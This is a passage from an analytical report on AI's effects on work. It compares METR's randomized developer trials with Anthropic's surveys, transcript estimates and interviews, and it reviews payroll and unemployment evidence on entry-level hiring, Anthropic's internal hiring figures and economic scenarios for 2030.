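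Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed a total of 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, rather than leaving the choice to them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown.

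Before the trial, forecasts of how much faster AI would make the developers ranged from 24% to 40%, according to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems interview with one of the researchers. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. They were wrong about their own work by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

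METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so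 their recorded hours are hard to interpret. The second trial makes it unlikely that the slowdown of early 2025 still applied to these developers a year later, but it provides little evidence of how much faster they had become.

### Why the estimates differ

AI can cut the time for the work done in a chat by 80% and still make the whole job slower. Suppose a programming task takes two hours, including 30 minutes of writing code. Claude cuts the 30 minutes to six, but the developer then spends 47 extra minutes testing and correcting the code. The whole task now takes 143 minutes, which is 19% longer, but an estimate based only on the conversation would show an 80% saving.

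The two studies also cover different people and tasks. METR's developers had years of experience and knew their projects well, so they had less to gain than newcomers would. Anthropic compares each user with a typical professional, regardless of the user's skill. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that much of experts' real work is harder than typing a request into ChatGPT. Claude's users also choose when to ask for help, while METR's random assignment included tasks for which a developer might never have used AI.

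METR (2026) also tried Anthropic's transcript method on its own staff, in an exploratory analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the employee with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once.

METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a check of 34 transcripts, the model usually guessed longer times than people did, and employees' own estimates of their speedup were lower than the transcript estimates. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5. Some of the work also wouldn't have happened without AI.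 An optional dashboard that would have taken two days by hand doesn't save two days if nobody would have built it. For one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see finished work from two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey probably attracted people with a strong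 interest in AI tools.

### What workers report

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each: 1,000 from a broad range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. In the broad group, 86% said AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. Among creative professionals, 97% reported saving time. Scientists were more doubtful, citing problems of trust or reliability in 79% of their interviews. One mathematician said that checking AI's output took about as much time as using it had saved.

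In these interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic compared this with the nearly even split in its August 2025 usage records. The results may differ because people see their work as more collaborative than it is, revise Claude's output later, or also use other companies' models. The two samples also contain different people. Another reason is that the interviews count people while the Index counts conversations. If two people each have five collaborative conversations and a third delegates 20 tasks in separate conversations, automation makes up two thirds of the conversations even though two thirds of the people mainly collaborate.

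Anthropic found the participants through crowdworker platforms, though all of them had another main job. People who take online tasks for extra money are probably more comfortable with new software than most workers, and those who dislike AI may have been less willing to talk to it.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, conducted 53 interviews and analyzed internal Claude Code data. According to *Anthropic Study* (2025), a news summary, staff said they used Claude for 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The summary also reports that staff said 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work.

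Anthropic's staff build the product, know it unusually well and have an interest in its success, so other companies can't expect the same results. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked for respondents' names, which may have discouraged criticism, and relied on their memory for the figures from a year earlier. It also offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so an average of 59% is less precise than it looks.

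Later evidence from Anthropic is based on records of output rather than opinions. The company's code contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that this would mean researchers' total output had more than doubled, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so this may not hold. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also found that output per person had risen and that human attention was becoming the bottleneck.

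The Economic Index Survey covers far more people, about 9,700, and Anthropic (2026) linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. 86% of respondents reported that AI had increased the speed of their work, 82% the scope and 69% the quality. About half thought AI could already do a substantial part of their job alone. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% said it could do 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90% and 4% said nearly all of them. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work.

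One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job.

People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and the meaning of their work. This may be because people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. The pattern remained after Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators also reported learning as much as everyone else, though people can lose skills without noticing.

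Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but answering was voluntary and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. The 86% figure therefore leaves out people who tried Claude, saved no time and soon gave up. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and 23% in management, and only 12% were women. Women delegated less than men even in similar occupations, with an automation share 7.3 percentage points lower, so a sample with more women would probably show less delegation.

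An earlier Anthropic survey, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), found that the users who reported the largest speedups were more worried about losing their jobs to AI. This seems to contradict the optimism of heavy delegators, but the results can both be true because the earlier one depends on how much faster people say they work and the later one on how they use Claude. A translator who works much faster with AI may fear that clients will need fewer translators, while a founder who hands whole tasks to Claude may expect to earn more.

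## Jobs and hiring: employment statistics, company studies and economic models

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning about jobs in 2026, according to Solis in *The Companies That Win With AI Won't Just Cut Costs*. US unemployment was still around 4.1% in September 2026, so there is no sign yet of the predicted rise. But overall unemployment is a poor test of the prediction about entry-level jobs, because entry-level office workers are a small share of the workforce and companies can shrink that group without firing anyone.

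Anthropic's own economists have been calmer about jobs. Peter McCrory argued in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable. Axios also pointed out that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. Both warnings about lost jobs and promises of growth serve that interest.

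### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence for an effect of AI on entry-level work comes from a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records show how many people of each age work in each occupation, but not whether AI does any of the work, so the researchers matched occupations to measures of AI exposure. These included the Index's open data on automation and augmentation, which let them compare occupations where automation dominates with those where augmentation does.

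In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, compared with 13% in an earlier version. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses came mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it, and companies changed how many young people they employed more than how much they paid them.

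The 16% fall is relative to less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared. If young people's employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations, a drop of about 8% in the exposed ones would produce a 16% relative fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for shocks to individual firms. If a company loses customers and cuts hiring in all jobs, exposed and unexposed jobs both shrink, and the comparison hardly changes. The result held when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely.

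These checks don't rule out every other cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. If a bank responded to higher rates by canceling software projects, it might have hired fewer junior programmers but as many junior tellers as before. Controlling for firm-level shocks and leaving out technology companies wouldn't remove that difference. The split between automation and augmentation helps somewhat, since there is no obvious reason for interest rates to affect hiring differently in occupations where AI automates work and those where it augments it. But the Index's first sample dates from December 2024, so its labels describe how people used Claude two years after the period began.

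### Observed exposure and unemployment

In March 2026 McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff, another Anthropic economist, published a measure called observed exposure. It combines the Index's usage records with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which give a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A task counts toward observed exposure if it is theoretically possible and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmented use gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average over the occupation's tasks:

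observed exposure = sum of (share of working time spent on a task × weight of that task)

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week entering data, which companies have fully automated with Claude, 30% writing letters with Claude's help, and 20% on the phone without using Claude. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%. Simple task coverage would be two out of three tasks, regardless of how long each takes.

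For computer and mathematical jobs as a group, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can keep people from using AI where it would work. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. The formula also creates some of the gap. If programmers used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it instead of delegating the task to it, their observed exposure would be only 50%. The share of work that involves AI can therefore be higher than 33%.

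Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and data entry workers have 67%. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders are among the 30% of workers with a score of zero.

The January 2026 Index report used a related measure, effective AI coverage, which weights tasks by working time and by how often Claude succeeds at them, but not by whether people automate them. Data entry workers rank high on both measures because they spend most of their time reading documents and entering the contents. If Claude often made mistakes on this work, only the January score would be lower.

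To look for job losses, Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. They estimated that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they should have seen a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but not a loss of one job in 200.

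The exposed and unexposed groups aren't close matches. Before ChatGPT, exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who more often had to work in person. Other shocks can also affect the groups differently, in either direction, so the difference between them could stay flat even if AI had an effect, because something else offset it.

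Massenkoff and McCrory found a weak sign of slower hiring among workers aged 22–25. The share of young people starting a new job each month stayed at about 2% in occupations with no exposure, but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the rate in the most exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a result that only just reached statistical significance. There was no such fall among older workers. TechInformed reported that Anthropic had reversed the labels of the two groups in the original chart and corrected them on March 8.

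Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other fields or gone back to school. The survey can't show whether they did. It also classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Unemployment in exposed occupations could therefore stay flat even if they had become much harder to enter.

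### Why the studies disagree

In October 2025, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale and colleagues looked for a broader change in the mix of occupations across the workforce. They reasoned that any major restructuring would move people from some kinds of work to others, but they found no remarkable shift.

Their result is compatible with the one from Stanford. Suppose exposed occupations employ 20% of all workers, and 8% of those workers are aged 22–25. If employment in the young group fell by 16%, those occupations would lose only about 1.3% of their jobs. The occupations' share of the workforce would drop from 20% to 19.8%, a change too small to notice among ordinary year-to-year changes.

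Studies of pay can also miss a drop in junior hiring. A study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found no measurable change in wages or hours despite heavy use of AI, according to The Decoder. If employers respond to AI by not filling junior jobs, as the ADP records suggest, existing workers' pay may not change. So far, the evidence points to a possible effect on young people entering exposed occupations and little or no effect on everyone else.

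Exposure scores based on usage add another source of disagreement because they partly measure who uses Claude. A call center adds nothing to the measured exposure of customer service if it uses another company's model or uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic has also tried harder to attract programmers than any other customers. If interest rates caused hiring of programmers to fall, observed exposure would still predict the fall.

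An outside forecast gives modest support to the observed exposure measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034 for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the theoretical ratings alone show no such relationship. The relationship is slight, however, and agreement with a forecast doesn't show that either the forecast or the exposure measure is right.

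The results also depend on choices that can't be derived from the data, such as giving augmentation half the weight of automation. Suppose people in one job use Claude as an assistant for 60% of their working time, and people in another have automated 25% of theirs. With a weight of one half, the first job scores 30% and the second 25%. With a weight of one third, the first job drops to 20%, below the second. The weight matters most for jobs near the line between exposed and not exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory repeated their unemployment analysis with different cutoffs for the exposed group, which partly addresses this objection but doesn't test the weights.

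At a Harvard event in September 2026, which 赵 described in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, McCrory offered two reasons why unemployment hasn't risen if AI saves as much time as users report. First, companies have to reorganize their data and their work, which is expensive and delays the gains. Second, people so far mostly use Claude in ways that make skilled workers more productive rather than replacing them. If the first reason is the main one, low unemployment today is weak evidence about the next few years.

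### Hiring at Anthropic

A company's records and managers can help explain why it hired fewer people, which national statistics can't show. In their October 2026 study of Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues presented the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that juniors' share of new technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and their share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. Openings for junior technical jobs have dropped sharply since December 2025.

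Anthropic was growing fast at the time, tripling in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the study. If technical hiring also tripled, from 100 to 300 people for example, while junior hires stayed at 27, the junior share would have fallen from 27% to 9%. The fall in the share alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic hired fewer juniors.

The total number of juniors probably rose. Technical teams' share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56%, as Сизов (2026) noted in *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді*. In a company three times as large, those shares would mean about 80% more junior technical staff than before. The drop in openings, which came late in the period, is better evidence of a real cut.

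In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the preference for experience in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. But the preference could also have causes that have little to do with Claude's abilities. Young companies often hire more senior people as they grow, and Anthropic can attract experienced engineers whom most employers couldn't.

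To test whether AI had raised output, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Adopters then added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. However, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, points out that engineers chose when to adopt. Someone about to start a large project has more reason to try an agent and would have written more code anyway.

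AI has already taken over the main task of some Anthropic employees. One design team wrote short texts for the website, such as the greetings on Claude.ai, until AI took over this work in the spring of 2026. The team then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Anthropic has had no layoffs, but this is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere, because a company that has tripled in size can find new work for such people much more easily than one that isn't growing.

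In the Guardian, outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report on its entry-level hiring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). The newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. A report that Claude can replace junior engineers also advertises Claude. The hiring figures could be correct, but outsiders can't check them.

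### Interviews at 58 customers

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's Copilot paper, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies included law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring.

According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), two thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI. Nine had cut outsourcing, for example of software development, customer service or legal work, and only two had laid people off because automation had eliminated their jobs. One startup estimated that it would need four times as many employees without AI. Of the AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited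 employees. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time they saved so they could spend it walking their dogs.

Studies that use only American data will miss jobs lost abroad when companies cut outsourcing. Contractors, especially those abroad, felt the effects of AI first, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. If an American company stops paying programmers in another country, US unemployment doesn't change and no US payroll record shows a loss.

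The researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to American business. All of the companies are US customers of Anthropic, so the sample leaves out those that tried Claude and gave up. "Reduced hiring" also depends on a manager's guess about how many people the company would have hired without AI. The startup with the fourfold estimate might never have raised the money to hire those employees. Managers may also find it easier to tell Anthropic's researchers about jobs they didn't fill than about people they fired.

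The interviews also suggest one way to keep entry-level jobs. AI can now draft some of the documents junior lawyers used to write, so at one law firm, junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. The juniors still learn to judge a document, but the joint reviews take up senior lawyers' time, and a firm focused only on this year's costs has little reason to adopt them.

### Scenarios for 2030

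*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how growth, wages and unemployment could change by 2030, based on assumptions about AI that users supply. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Korinek also sits on Anthropic's advisory council. In the model, AI speeds up some of a job's tasks, takes over others and creates new ones. Productivity rises as AI automates cognitive work, and displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations.

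The table shows the three main scenarios. The assumptions follow 鲍's account in *Anthropic又发文*, and the GDP comparison uses the dollar figures in Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Assumptions about AI | US GDP in January 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | An economic impact like the internet's | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
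| Substantial | Can do half of knowledge work, mostly on its own, but many employers haven't adopted it | 8% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4%, and knowledge workers' pay stagnates |
| Extreme | Outperforms people at most knowledge tasks, creates almost no new ones for them, and spreads quickly | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

Unemployment stays within its historical range unless AI more than roughly doubles the normal rate of growth, according to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In the substantial scenario, AI is already very capable, but slow adoption gives people time to move to other work. The extreme scenario has no such delay and usually requires AI that improves itself. Hardly any new knowledge tasks appear, so knowledge workers can't move to them. Programmers might have to retrain as electricians, which takes far longer than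 switching to another office job.

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy would be 32% larger than without AI, which roughly offsets the smaller share, so workers as a group would earn about as much as they would have without AI. Nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, and the median answers fit the substantial scenario, though views varied widely. Amodei's warning is closer to the extreme scenario. If half of all workers did cognitive work and nearly one in five of them were unemployed, that group alone would leave almost 10% of the workforce without a job, near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10–20%.
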